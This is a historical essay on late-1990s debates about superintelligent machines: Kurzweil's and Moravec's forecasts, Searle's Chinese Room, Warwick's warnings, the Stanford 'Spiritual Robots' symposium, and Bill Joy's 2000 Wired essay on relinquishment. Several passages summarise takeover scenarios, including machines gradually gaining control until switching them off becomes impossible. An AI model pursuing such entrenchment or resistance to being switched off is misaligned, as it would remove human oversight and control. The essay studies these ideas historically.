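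He expected human-level machines to develop from household appliances. In a talk transcribed on organism.earth, he described a robot vacuum cleaner that would map the house by itself. A general-purpose robot with roughly the mental capacity of a lizard would follow by about 2010. A decade later robots would learn from reward and punishment, as a mouse does. Their successors would rehearse actions in an internal simulation of the world, and the generation after that would reason abstractly. *BOOK* (GBurch1, 1998), a summary of *Robot* for the Extropians' email list, dates human-level machines to 2040, while Killheffer gives 2050.

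Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built reading machines for the blind, expected humans to merge with machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a $1,000 computer would have the computing capacity of a human brain by 2019, and that a machine would have the full range of human mental abilities by 2029. He also predicted that people would scan their brains and run the result as software. Killheffer reports that Kurzweil thought most people would have done so by 2099. Slashdot's *Review:The Age of Spiritual Machines* noted that in 1990 he had correctly predicted the spread of the Internet and a computer's victory over the world chess champion.

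Kurzweil and Moravec both compared the brain with computer hardware, but they estimated its computing power differently. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Moravec estimated how much computing it takes to do the job of a small patch of nerve tissue, such as detecting edges in an image, and scaled that up to about 10¹⁴. His figure was lower because, as he explained in his talk, efficient code can replace a few hundred neurons at once.

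A two-hundredfold disagreement about the brain's speed is less than eight doublings, so if computing power doubles every eighteen months, it moves the forecast date by only about eleven years. A much stronger objection to such forecasts is the question of who will write the software, which neither calculation covers. Kurzweil's answer was that scientists would copy the brain's own methods by examining it in microscopic detail.

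### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, two months after Warwick's book appeared. *Newsweek* had billed the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". The philosopher John Searle, of the University of California at Berkeley, recalled in *The New York Review of Books* that reporters kept asking him whether the result was a blow to human dignity. He told them it was no more of a blow than a pocket calculator's ability to do arithmetic.

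Searle explained clearly how the machine won. If a player has eight possible moves, the opponent has several replies to each, the player has several answers to each reply, and so on, until there are too many positions for anyone to examine. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and typically looked twelve moves ahead, counting both sides. It scored each final position on some 8,000 factors, such as lost pieces and freedom of movement, and worked backwards to find the move that led to the best result. Kasparov might consider a few hundred positions. Searle concluded that Kasparov had really played against a team of engineers.

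Much of the public came to a similar opinion. According to American Heritage, once the excitement died down, most people took the win to show that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. That is true but leaves out Warwick's claim that machines would overtake people by being different from them. Deep Blue was a small example, since it beat Kasparov whether or not it knew it was playing chess. Searle compared it to a steel robot that could carry a football through any tackle. He thought such a robot would mean nothing for human football, but it would still matter to anyone in its way.

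### The philosophers' reviews

Searle made these remarks on 8 April 1999 in "I Married a Computer", a long review of Kurzweil's book. He first assumed, for the sake of argument, that "everything Kurzweil says about the increase in computational power is true". He then argued that none of it mattered to consciousness.

Searle's main argument was the Chinese Room, which he first published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers so good that they think he understands the language, though he understands none of it. A computer running the same program does only what the man does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He added that simulating a thing does not produce it, so a perfect computer model of the brain need not be conscious, just as a perfect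 model of the stomach will not digest a pizza.

Kurzweil's reply appeared in The New York Review of Books on 20 May. He said that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and the billions of notes needed to follow it. He wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." He also said he was proposing working replacements for brains, not simulations, and that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest a pizza. Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" could mean either that a device behaves as if it were conscious or that it actually is. He said that if the man cannot get from symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole room.

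Kurzweil and Searle disagreed about whether a machine could be conscious, and neither mentioned danger. Kurzweil had the stronger argument about the man in Searle's Chinese room, because what is true of a part need not be true of the whole. Searle was more convincing about behaviour, since a machine that says it is conscious might simply have a program for saying so.

Colin McGinn, a philosopher at Rutgers University, reviewed Kurzweil and Moravec for the *New York Times* in January 1999, along with a book by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. Tech Monitor reported that he criticised all three for relying too much on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can converse like a person. He accepted their technical forecasts more or less at face value. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, Moravec (1999) complained that McGinn had called John Searle's Chinese Room argument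 "devastating". Moravec estimated that answering by rule book would take 50,000 years of labour for each second of intelligent conversation, and said the understanding would be in the mountain of paper. His longer *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* is also entirely about consciousness.

The philosophers raised strong objections to what Kurzweil and Moravec were promising. If Searle was right, a person who paid to have their brain scanned and their body discarded would die, and the software would go on claiming to be them. Moravec's calm about extinction also depended on consciousness, because it is hard to take pride in descendants that feel nothing. These objections did not weaken Warwick's argument, which needed only machines that could outwit people. A machine in charge of his missile network would be dangerous even if it were not conscious. People took a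 long time to absorb this distinction. KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) introduces a debate at MIT on whether engineers could build conscious machines or only "super-intelligent robotic 'zombies'".

### Reviewers who discussed replacement

A few people responded to the prospect of machines replacing humanity. Killheffer had always championed AI and had cheered for Deep Blue, so he was surprised to find himself resisting. He agreed in principle with much of Moravec's reasoning, but decided that "No species should accept extinction without a fight". He thought Kurzweil and Moravec both relied too heavily on inevitability and forgot to ask why anyone would want the future they described. He suggested that people might choose not to build such robots, or might make sure the robots never took control, but he did not say how to do either.

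More than 300 people attended "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", a symposium that the sociologist Rob Kling organised at Indiana University on 6 March 1999. Gary Chapman, who ran a technology policy project at the University of Texas, described it in the Los Angeles Times in *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* Kling asked where superintelligent machines were supposed to come from: "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" He saw companies wanting robot arms and programs for particular jobs, but little demand for general intelligence. He also thought people should worry more about their dependence on stupid systems, such as those with the year 2000 bug.

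Kling's argument was a better reply to the warning than the Chinese Room, because it gave a reason to think nobody would build the machine. But demand can change once a product exists. Moravec also had an answer to Kling in his sequence of appliances, in which each robot sells because it is a bit more useful than the last, and nobody has to order a superhuman one.

Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas, took a position rare among AI researchers at the time. He called AI one of the half-dozen greatest scientific challenges and said people had a duty to investigate the mind, but added that knowing how to split atoms did not oblige anyone to build a nuclear arsenal that could destroy life. Chapman preferred Searle's argument and, like McGinn, called it devastating.

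Most of the other reviews questioned the authors' credibility. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, associated robots with "the lonely fantasies of computer hackers". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot wrote in *Science* that Kurzweil's mistakes in history and philosophy inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* repeats that line. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review for applied mathematicians, Case (2000) found little in the history of AI to support Moravec's thesis. Case had a point, since AI researchers had been over-optimistic before. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

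### Kevin Warwick and the British press

Warwick got far more publicity and abuse in Britain than the others. In August 1998 a surgeon put a glass capsule containing a transponder under the skin of his arm. For nine days, doors at his department opened as he approached, lights came on, and a computer said "Hello, Professor Warwick!" *Salon* reported that the *Guardian* had called this "a stunt in cybernetics" and that Glasgow's *Herald* had described him as a "publicity-hungry scientist, out there on the funding stump".

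The technology website The Register nicknamed Warwick "Captain Cyborg" and regularly wrote about him. Its article *Waking up to Warwick* (2000) printed a letter from a man with a cybernetics degree from Reading. He was removing the word "cybernetics" from his CV because an interviewer who had read Warwick's books had decided that the subject was fictional. The letter is anonymous and The Register was openly hostile to Warwick, but it describes a plausible way for a colourful warning to hurt people who had nothing to do with it. The article ended with the hope that Warwick would give up his "Cassandra teachings", although the comparison doesn't work as an insult because Cassandra's prophecies were true.

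The dispute peaked when the Royal Institution in London chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for children in December 2000. Michael Faraday had started the lectures in 1825, and Channel 4 was to broadcast them. Simon Colton wrote *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000) on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest society of AI researchers. He called Warwick "a masterful self-publicist on fashionable but debatable science" and pointed out that a badge on his shirt would have opened the doors just as well as an implant. Colton compared people who foretold the future of computing to astrologers. He grouped Warwick with the mathematician Roger Penrose, who said computers would never be intelligent.

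Colton was right about the badge, but his case against the forecast was weak. He said that most AI researchers disagreed with Warwick, but cited no survey. He also said that his society preferred to "refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI", which left it with no forecast to set against Warwick's. The society considered holding a "robots won't rule" conference to answer him, according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). It also considered complaining to the advertising regulator because the Royal Institution had billed him as an AI expert.

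The Royal Institution had received 28 complaints, and its director of operations, Alan Winter, said some looked remarkably similar. He defended Warwick as a respected academic and a good communicator. Warwick said the lectures were meant to excite children. A father who had taken his son to all of them wrote to Times Higher Education that they were balanced, and that scientists always seemed to attack any colleague who reached a wide audience.

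*Slaves of the machines* (Times Higher Education, 2000), Sian Griffiths's review of Warwick's next book, was kinder. She said that the idea of becoming cyborgs to escape slavery sounded "supremely silly" when stated baldly, and that his habit of hyping his claims had hurt his standing with colleagues. But she also thought universities would be more fun with more professors like him.

Techdirt's *Captain Cyborg Makes It To Newsweek* (2002) reported that Warwick, accused of seeking publicity, admitted that he liked it and that it helped him get funding. But he may also have been sincere. He had told *Salon*, "Yes, I believe in the doom and gloom, unfortunately." His critics had good reason to distrust his experiments, but few of them said what was wrong with his argument about the off switch.

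### The Extropians wanted it sooner

The people who took superintelligence most seriously in the 1990s were often the most eager for it. On the Extropians' email list, Linksvayer reported on Kurzweil's January 1999 talk and praised him for presenting his ideas with "No hint of 'gee whiz'". Linksvayer looked forward to computer artists so inventive that human artists would copy them.

In October 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty and much more cheerful than he was later, when he became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. After another member posted *Salon*'s interview with Warwick, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* that he strongly approved of Warwick's "high-tech playfulness". He called it the right attitude for facing a future of nanotechnological weapons and artificial intelligence "without panicking".

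That post shows enthusiasm but no urgency. In other writing of the time, however, Yudkowsky argued for reaching the singularity as soon as possible. About 150,000 people died every day, and he thought a superintelligence could stop this. He also wanted it to arrive before molecular weapons. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, an assumption he later rejected as a serious mistake. On that assumption, delay was the main danger, and the institute he helped to found in 2000 set out to build a superintelligence.

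Some Extropians worried about their public image instead. Russell (2000), in *Robotics and Bad Press*, called Warwick "a glutton for the media". Russell feared that the public would associate his stunts with transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and that this would hold back "our desired progress". Colton's committee made the same complaint three months later, though its members wanted nearly the opposite future.

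### The Stanford symposium of 1 April 2000

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought Kurzweil and Moravec deserved a proper hearing. He invited them to Stanford for a public symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The webcast's description, preserved in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, included a question about their predictions: "Reasonable fact or complete fiction?" According to an eyewitness report in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), 700 to 800 people came, more than the hall could hold.

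Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. He did not want another debate on whether a machine could be conscious, so he invited nobody who believed that a mind needs a biological brain. Slashdot's *Spiritual Robots Symposium* (2000), which announced the event, had asked for that debate, remarking that "Aibo, after all, is not Fido", a reference to Sony's robot dog. Hofstadter's choice excluded the firmest sceptics, but it gave the speakers an afternoon to discuss what the machines might do and when they might arrive, which Searle and McGinn had mostly passed over.

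Craig Kaplan recorded Hofstadter's two routes to the destruction of the planet in notes that appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). Either intelligent machines take over (the "High IQ" version) or tiny replicators turn everything into grey goo (the "Low IQ" version). Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose essay on these dangers had just appeared in *Wired*, added engineered diseases to the list. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large teams, while the new dangers needed mainly knowledge. He proposed relinquishment, or not developing the most dangerous technologies at all.

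Moravec replied that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero", because any company that slightly improved its processes would grow at the expense of the others. He expected society to develop defences, as animals had evolved immune systems. He said that knowledge of how to make dynamite had spread everywhere and the world had coped, and that if someone released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had worked on making it. His argument is reassuring only if the first attack leaves enough people alive to respond, which Joy doubted. It is also a weak guide to machines that are cleverer than the people defending against them.

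Ralph Merkle, speaking for molecular manufacturing, said that the technology could save lives and that giving up research would leave it to "bad guys". Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive. The eyewitness thought Merkle dodged the question.

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, gave the most direct answer to the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" In the version of his talk on The Technium under that title, he argued that new species rarely replace old ones. They usually find their own niche, and most extinctions have other causes, such as changes in climate. He said nobody feels threatened by a calculator, though it is better at arithmetic than anyone, because it is so unlike a person. He expected most artificial minds to be alien in the same way, and thought people should bring them up to be good citizens. Kelly's list of causes leaves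 out humans, who have driven many species to extinction without wanting their niches, often by clearing the land they lived on.

Frank Drake, the astronomer who searched for radio signals from other civilisations, talked mostly about telescopes, which left John Holland and John Koza as the panel's doubters. Both had spent their careers evolving programs by a kind of artificial selection. Holland had invented the method, and Koza had extended it to whole computer programs.

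Holland said that software was not improving nearly as fast as hardware, which doubled every eighteen months. He thought a lizard has to solve much more complicated problems than chess or Go. AI reminded him of fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades without success because the theory wasn't good enough. But he didn't dismiss the danger. He recalled that the builders of the first atomic bomb had faced similar risks, and he favoured bodies that would regulate the work and discuss it openly. He thought the important thing was to avoid irreversible mistakes.

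Koza took the brain to have about 10¹² connections, each working in about a thousandth of a second, so one second of brain activity comes to 10¹⁵ operations, which he called a "brain-second". His evolved programs had begun to match human performance on particular problems only when he used between one and three brain-seconds of computing on them. A desktop computer doing a billion operations a second would need nearly twelve days to complete one brain-second. Most estimates of the number of connections are at least a hundred times higher than Koza's, which would make the gap even larger. Kurzweil made the good point in reply that once a program has learned to do something, anyone can copy it, so the learning has to be done only once.

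Kurzweil was the most confident speaker about hardware. According to Kaplan, he said that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all the human brains on earth by 2050. In his book he had predicted that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one brain in 2019. Getting from one brain to about nine billion between those dates would take 33 doublings, or one every eleven months. Moore's law, the trend in the number of components on a chip, was slower, but Kurzweil believed the rate of growth was itself increasing.

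Late in the afternoon he read out a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on hardware and software in case it did harm. The audience laughed, and Joy looked hurt. About half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that developing everything as fast as possible, without any caution, was probably naive.

### Two dismissals in Pittsburgh

Several of the same speakers took part in a conference at Carnegie Mellon on 19 October 2000. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) mocked most of them as believers and said that nobody there had considered that intelligent machines might "simply prove a bust". Its own reporting contradicts this. Raj Reddy, founder of the university's Robotics Institute, opened his talk by saying that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. He did not believe society would spend "billions of dollars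 to create robots that exceed human capabilities". He also predicted that people would record every moment of their lives for less than the price of a pizza, and that their great-great-grandchildren could converse with the recordings.

Reddy's objection was similar to Kling's and could be tested. Companies have since spent far more than billions on the attempt, though mostly on software.

David Gelernter was a computer scientist at Yale whom Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had badly injured with a letter bomb in 1993. He said that a computer would not be intelligent until it could reproduce the whole range of human mental life, including emotions and dreams. His claim, unlike Searle's argument, bears on the danger, because a machine that could not think could not outwit anybody. But Gelernter assumed that a machine has to think as people do to match them, and Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at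 chess without emotions or dreams.

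## 2000: Bill Joy's essay in Wired and the reaction to it

Bill Joy began to worry about intelligent machines in the autumn of 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil and John Searle argue in a hotel bar over whether a robot could be conscious. All three were attending a conference organised by the technology writer George Gilder. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction. He was less interested in Searle's objection than in the fact that Kurzweil, whom he respected, expected such machines soon.

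Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation about what would happen if computer scientists built machines that did everything better than people. It described how machines could gain control without people surrendering or the machines seizing power. People would let them make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society was too complicated for anyone else to run and switching them off "would amount to suicide". Warwick had said much the same about the Internet. The book didn't reveal until the next page that the author was Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose victims included Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy began showing friends the passage and watching their reactions when they learned who wrote it. He considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the reasoning deserved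 an answer.

Joy (2000) argued in *Wired*'s April cover story, *Why the future doesn't need us*, that people should give up some technologies before anyone had built them.

### Joy's argument

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as "GNR". By nanotechnology he meant Drexler's molecular manufacturing. He thought these fields were more dangerous than earlier ones because their products could copy themselves, so one robot, germ or assembler could become many, while a bomb goes off only once. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying is a nuisance that can bring down a whole system. The same process in these new technologies could cause physical damage.

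He then asked who would be able to use such things. He contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which required rare materials, a point he repeated at Stanford a few weeks later. Chemical and biological weapons, he added, had also tended to require large programmes. He wrote of the new technologies, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." A small group, or one angry person, could then do what only states had been able to do. He recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family by releasing a disease, and remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician.

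Joy did not expect developers to stop voluntarily. Government laboratories had built the weapons of the twentieth century, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, in small steps that each looked sensible. He also thought engineers overestimated their ability to design things. He had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and he saw no reason to expect replicators to be more reliable.

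Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" is an exaggeration. Growing a germ and spreading it takes laboratory skill that can't be learned from reading. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 it killed no one, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Joy also skips the problem of how to make the first assembler, which *Nanosystems* had left open. His point is stronger if it applies to the second user, because once somebody has made a replicator, the next person needs only a sample.

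Joy considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. Some people had suggested colonising space, but he pointed out that most of humanity would stay behind and that the same problems might follow the colonists. Drexler had suggested an "active shield", an immune system for the living world made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and Joy thought nothing could stop a shield from attacking the biosphere. He then extended this objection, in a few lines, to every defence against engineered germs and robots. This was much too quick, because vaccines and disease monitoring are also defences, and they are far less dangerous than smallpox.

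Having ruled these out, Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He argued that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so the United States would have armed its enemies by inventing them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this policy into a treaty. Joy wanted a similar but much larger verification system for GNR, with inspections of both laboratories and computer networks, and new legal protection for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy, and that inspectors would struggle because the new technologies' military and commercial uses were hard to separate.

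The Biological Weapons Convention was a poor model for the limits Joy proposed. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. It is also much less restrictive than Joy's proposal. Countries that signed it agreed to give up weapons, but their biologists went on studying the same germs to cure the diseases. Joy wanted to limit the knowledge itself, though he never listed what scientists would have to stop studying.

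Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", and that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. Both forecasts depended on the news that molecular electronics, meaning circuits with single molecules as their components, had become practical. Joy had spoken about the ethics of nanotechnology at Foresight's first conference in 1989, but he lost interest after physicists persuaded him that it might never work, or not for a long time. The physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him about the progress in molecular electronics in the summer of 1999, and Joy concluded that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030, which means doubling in power every eighteen months for thirty years.

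Joy also took the news about molecular electronics as a sign that assemblers were close. That doesn't follow, because a molecule that switches a current on and off can't pick up another molecule and bond it to a third. Molecular electronics did not become the "enormously lucrative" industry he expected within the decade, and nobody had built an assembler by 2020. Silicon chips kept improving anyway, and his date for intelligent machines has held up far better than his date for assemblers.

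### The 30 per cent risk of extinction

Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was "at least 30 percent", without saying what period it covered.

Joy's figure of a 30 per cent risk of extinction came from Leslie. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a 1996 Times Higher Education review of Leslie's book *The End of the World*, quotes him as "inclined to say" that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Joy subtracted correctly, but he didn't mention that the estimate covered five centuries or that Leslie found it encouraging. If the risk is the same in every century, a 30 per cent chance of extinction over five centuries means about 7 per cent in each, because 0.93 to the fifth power is roughly 0.7. Joy was writing about the next thirty years, so readers would naturally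 have applied the figure to that period.

Leslie was also counting every danger he could think of, including nuclear war, the loss of the ozone layer, asteroids and accidents in physics laboratories. In *The end is nigh*, an article published shortly before the book, Leslie (1996) guessed that grey goo was two or three centuries away. He considered ordinary computers a nearer threat, partly because they helped control nuclear weapons.

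Much of Leslie's pessimism came from the doomsday argument, a probabilistic argument devised by the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Leslie estimated that about one in ten of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today have a fairly ordinary place in its history, but if it goes on to fill the galaxy, they are among the first one in ten million. Leslie thought people should hesitate to believe that their position is so exceptional, and should therefore take an early end more seriously. In the article he said that he had put the risk of extinction within five hundred years at about 5 per cent based on the known dangers, and that the doomsday argument had made him raise it to 40 per cent.

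Joy wrote in an endnote that accepting the doomsday argument would make the probability of extinction "substantially higher", but Leslie's article suggests that most of the 30 per cent already came from that argument. Philosophers still dispute it, and anyone who rejects it is left with something like the original 5 per cent, or about 1 per cent a century. Leslie himself called that figure a "guesstimate". His reviewer, the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell, complained that after so much discussion of method Leslie had simply reported what he felt. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) still thought that humans "may well have a good chance" of lasting another five centuries.

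### Why people listened to Joy

The magazine went on sale on Monday 13 March 2000. By Friday Joy had appeared on NPR, Charlie Rose's interview programme, CNN, *Good Morning America*, CNBC, Fox News and Canadian television, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*. Drexler had told a Senate subcommittee about nanotechnology in 1992 and got no coverage. Yet the part of Joy's essay about grey goo came mostly from Drexler, including a quoted passage from *Engines of Creation* about tough bacteria that reduce the biosphere to dust.

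Markoff (2000) explained in the *New York Times* that this was news because such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy had written an early version of the Unix operating system, helped to found Sun Microsystems, worked on the Java programming language and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. Kurzweil later compared him to George Soros, the currency speculator, whose mild criticisms of capitalism had caused a similar stir. But a week earlier Joy had published a cheerful cover story in *Fortune* called "Digital Wonders". He told Markoff that *Fortune* had asked about the short term and *Wired* about the long term.

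Joy's reputation was good evidence that he was sane and knew about computers, but not that he had special knowledge of germs or of chemistry, where the main doubts about assemblers lay. Markoff asked Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from Microsoft, and the computer designer Danny Hillis for comment, but he quoted no chemist or biologist. Myhrvold said people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightened them, and that they usually claimed the next generation of inventions was "really different". Joy was making that claim, but he had given reasons for it, which Myhrvold did not discuss.

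Wired's own promotion also added to the publicity. Virginia Postrel, editor-at-large of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the essay a "childish manifesto" by a "techno-celebrity". In *Joy, to the World*, she wrote that *Wired* had always had a genius for publicity and that its "hype machine" was running again. In *Rants & Raves* (2000), the letters pages of *Wired*'s July issue, the editors called the essay a landmark and repeated a London newspaper's report that people were comparing it to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The comparison flatters Joy, because physicists had already split uranium atoms in the laboratory when Einstein wrote, whereas nobody had seen a working assembler when Joy did.

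### Silicon Valley, *Wired*'s readers and the Extropians

Three weeks after the essay appeared, Wired News reported that Silicon Valley was unimpressed, under the headline "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'" (Chaudhry, 2000). Joy agreed that there had been no "broad outpouring of concern" in the industry and said that ordinary people seemed better able to see the point. Jennifer Cobb, a theologian who had worked in the industry for twenty years, attributed the lack of concern to everyone's rush to take a company public. John Koza, who worked on genetic programming, said scientists had discussed these issues in the early 1990s. Hans Moravec, who worked in Pittsburgh rather than the Valley, said people would turn into robots and called this "both inevitable and desirable".

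The essay did interest programmers. When Slashdot linked to it in a post titled *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, readers left 408 comments. *Wired*'s July letters included several from the heads of large computer companies. Scott McNealy, who ran Sun, said Joy's record as a forecaster was a reason to think harder about his worries. Jim Clark, the founder of Netscape, doubted that any group of scientists would be large enough to stop a line of research, but offered to help. Eric Schmidt, then at Novell and soon to run Google, thought Joy had forgotten that people change their behaviour when they see a threat coming. Jim Gray of Microsoft was more pessimistic: "For some problems, there are no solutions." They had all plainly read the essay, but none proposed to change anything they were doing.

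Other letters were more sympathetic. Harold Kroto, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the buckyball, was also apprehensive. The physicist Mel Schwartz, another laureate, thought the problems were probably "more serious and closer at hand" than most people imagined. A Los Angeles group of doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons gave Joy an award. A class of fourteen-year-olds in northern Italy wrote that he had made them anxious, and a teacher in Colorado reported that his brightest pupils did not want to think about the subject.

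The magazine chose these letters from a larger number, so they don't measure opinion among its readers. Nearly all the admirers praised Joy for raising the matter, but hardly any endorsed relinquishment. Charles Hoffacker, an Episcopal priest in Michigan, was one of the few who did. Kroto wanted to educate politicians and the public, and the computer scientist Larry Smarr wanted a meeting like the one at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA.

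The physicist Freeman Dyson admired those biologists too, but thought Joy's article was more likely to spread distrust than to produce another Asilomar. He also said the real danger to human existence came from biotechnology, not nanotechnology, because anybody who built a self-reproducing robot would have to borrow its design from biology. Richard Wallace, who had written the chatbot Alice, was more worried about money. He wrote that most people in AI were "barely scratching out a living" and did not need publicity that frightened investors.

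Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable. He asked why Joy had left out computing, the technology they both worked on. Computers were already raising questions about privacy. Vets were putting identity chips in pets, and Karin wondered whether children would be next.

The Extropians were angrier, because Joy had entered a discussion they had been having for a decade. At first, though, their reaction was friendly. M. E. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a message to their email list on the day the magazine came out, had expected "vapid" happy talk but found the essay very thoughtful. By June, *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) reported that the list had criticised Joy harshly. It counted responses from 85 readers in the July issue, expressed disappointment that most were favourable,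 and predicted that every pressure group would soon have a list of things for other people to relinquish.

The programmer Hal Finney made the sharpest criticism on the list. He thought the label GNR was misleading, because audiences in 2000 were afraid of only one of its three technologies. Grey goo seemed too remote to them, and the robot takeover sounded like old worries about automation. Engineered plagues frightened people, who were already nervous about genetically modified food, but Finney considered these a modern kind of biological weapon and thought Joy was presenting an old danger as a new one. Finney was right that the case for plagues was much stronger than the rest, and that Joy had used it to make the other two more persuasive. But he underestimated the biological danger, since new methods can make an old weapon available to many more people.

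### Could anyone give it up alone?

Most opponents of relinquishment thought that others would continue the research. Ralph Merkle told Chaudhry that relinquishment was foolish "if you consider the possibility of other countries developing the technology". John Gilmore, a co-founder of a civil-liberties group for Internet users, wrote to Wired that a ban would drive the work into secret laboratories and leave everyone else unprepared. He thought a world police force might try to stop the work, but expected that to succeed about as well as the war on drugs.

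Max More, a philosopher and a leader of the Extropians, gave the fullest version in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He began by complaining that Joy had ignored everything the Foresight Institute and the Extropians had written. This was partly unfair, since Joy had described Foresight's purpose and cited a paper on regulation from its website. More also misremembered the conversation in the bar, replacing Searle with Moravec.

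More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, which says that belief in God is the best bet because hell is infinitely bad and belief requires little sacrifice. Relinquishing a technology is worthwhile if (p − q) × L is larger than C, where p is the chance of extinction if everybody carries on, q is the chance if some people relinquish the technology, L is the loss if humanity dies out, and C is the harm from going without the technology. He agreed that L was enormous. But he thought six billion people would never all agree to stop, and that if only the responsible ones did, q would be higher than p, because the technology would belong to people full of "hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He also thought C was huge, since it included the deaths of everyone the new medicine would have saved.

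Whether q is higher or lower than p depends on the kind of disaster. If a laboratory might release a replicator by accident, each laboratory that stops work makes an accident less likely, whatever the others do. More's argument works only for deliberate attacks, and only if having the technology helps to defend against it. Owning one dangerous germ does not protect against a different one, but researchers may have to study a germ to make a vaccine against it.

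More said that the spread of nuclear weapons showed how hopeless such agreements were, but by 2000, fifty-five years after Hiroshima, only eight countries had the weapons. The history of the biological weapons treaty supports both sides of the argument in part. The Soviet Union cheated, as More would have predicted, and the United States came to no obvious harm by keeping its word. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its scientists had continued to work on defences.

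Merkle's other argument was weaker. He told Chaudhry that markets had "worked pretty well so far" and had not led to any major concerns. But markets can't correct a mistake after an extinction, and a company can't insure itself against destroying the biosphere. On this point, Joy had quoted the engineer David Forrest, who observed that if developers were liable for the full damage, in theory nobody should ever develop nanotechnology.

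More ultimately disagreed with Joy about values rather than probabilities. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the right choice, because he valued knowledge and progress above "mere survival". A person can coherently want that for himself, but it is harder to justify as a policy for six billion people. Tom Cantlon, a computer consultant, had asked "Who gets to decide?" in his letter to *Wired*.

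### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil was an unusual opponent because he thought Joy was right about the dangers and often defended him against people who said the machines were impossible. He objected to how broad Joy's proposed ban was. In *Promise + Peril*, an article for the trade paper *Interactive Week*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of hundreds of separate efforts to make things smaller. He also argued that nobody should tell cancer patients their treatments had been cancelled because a terrorist might misuse the research. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which scientists would give up particular designs and keep the rest of the field.

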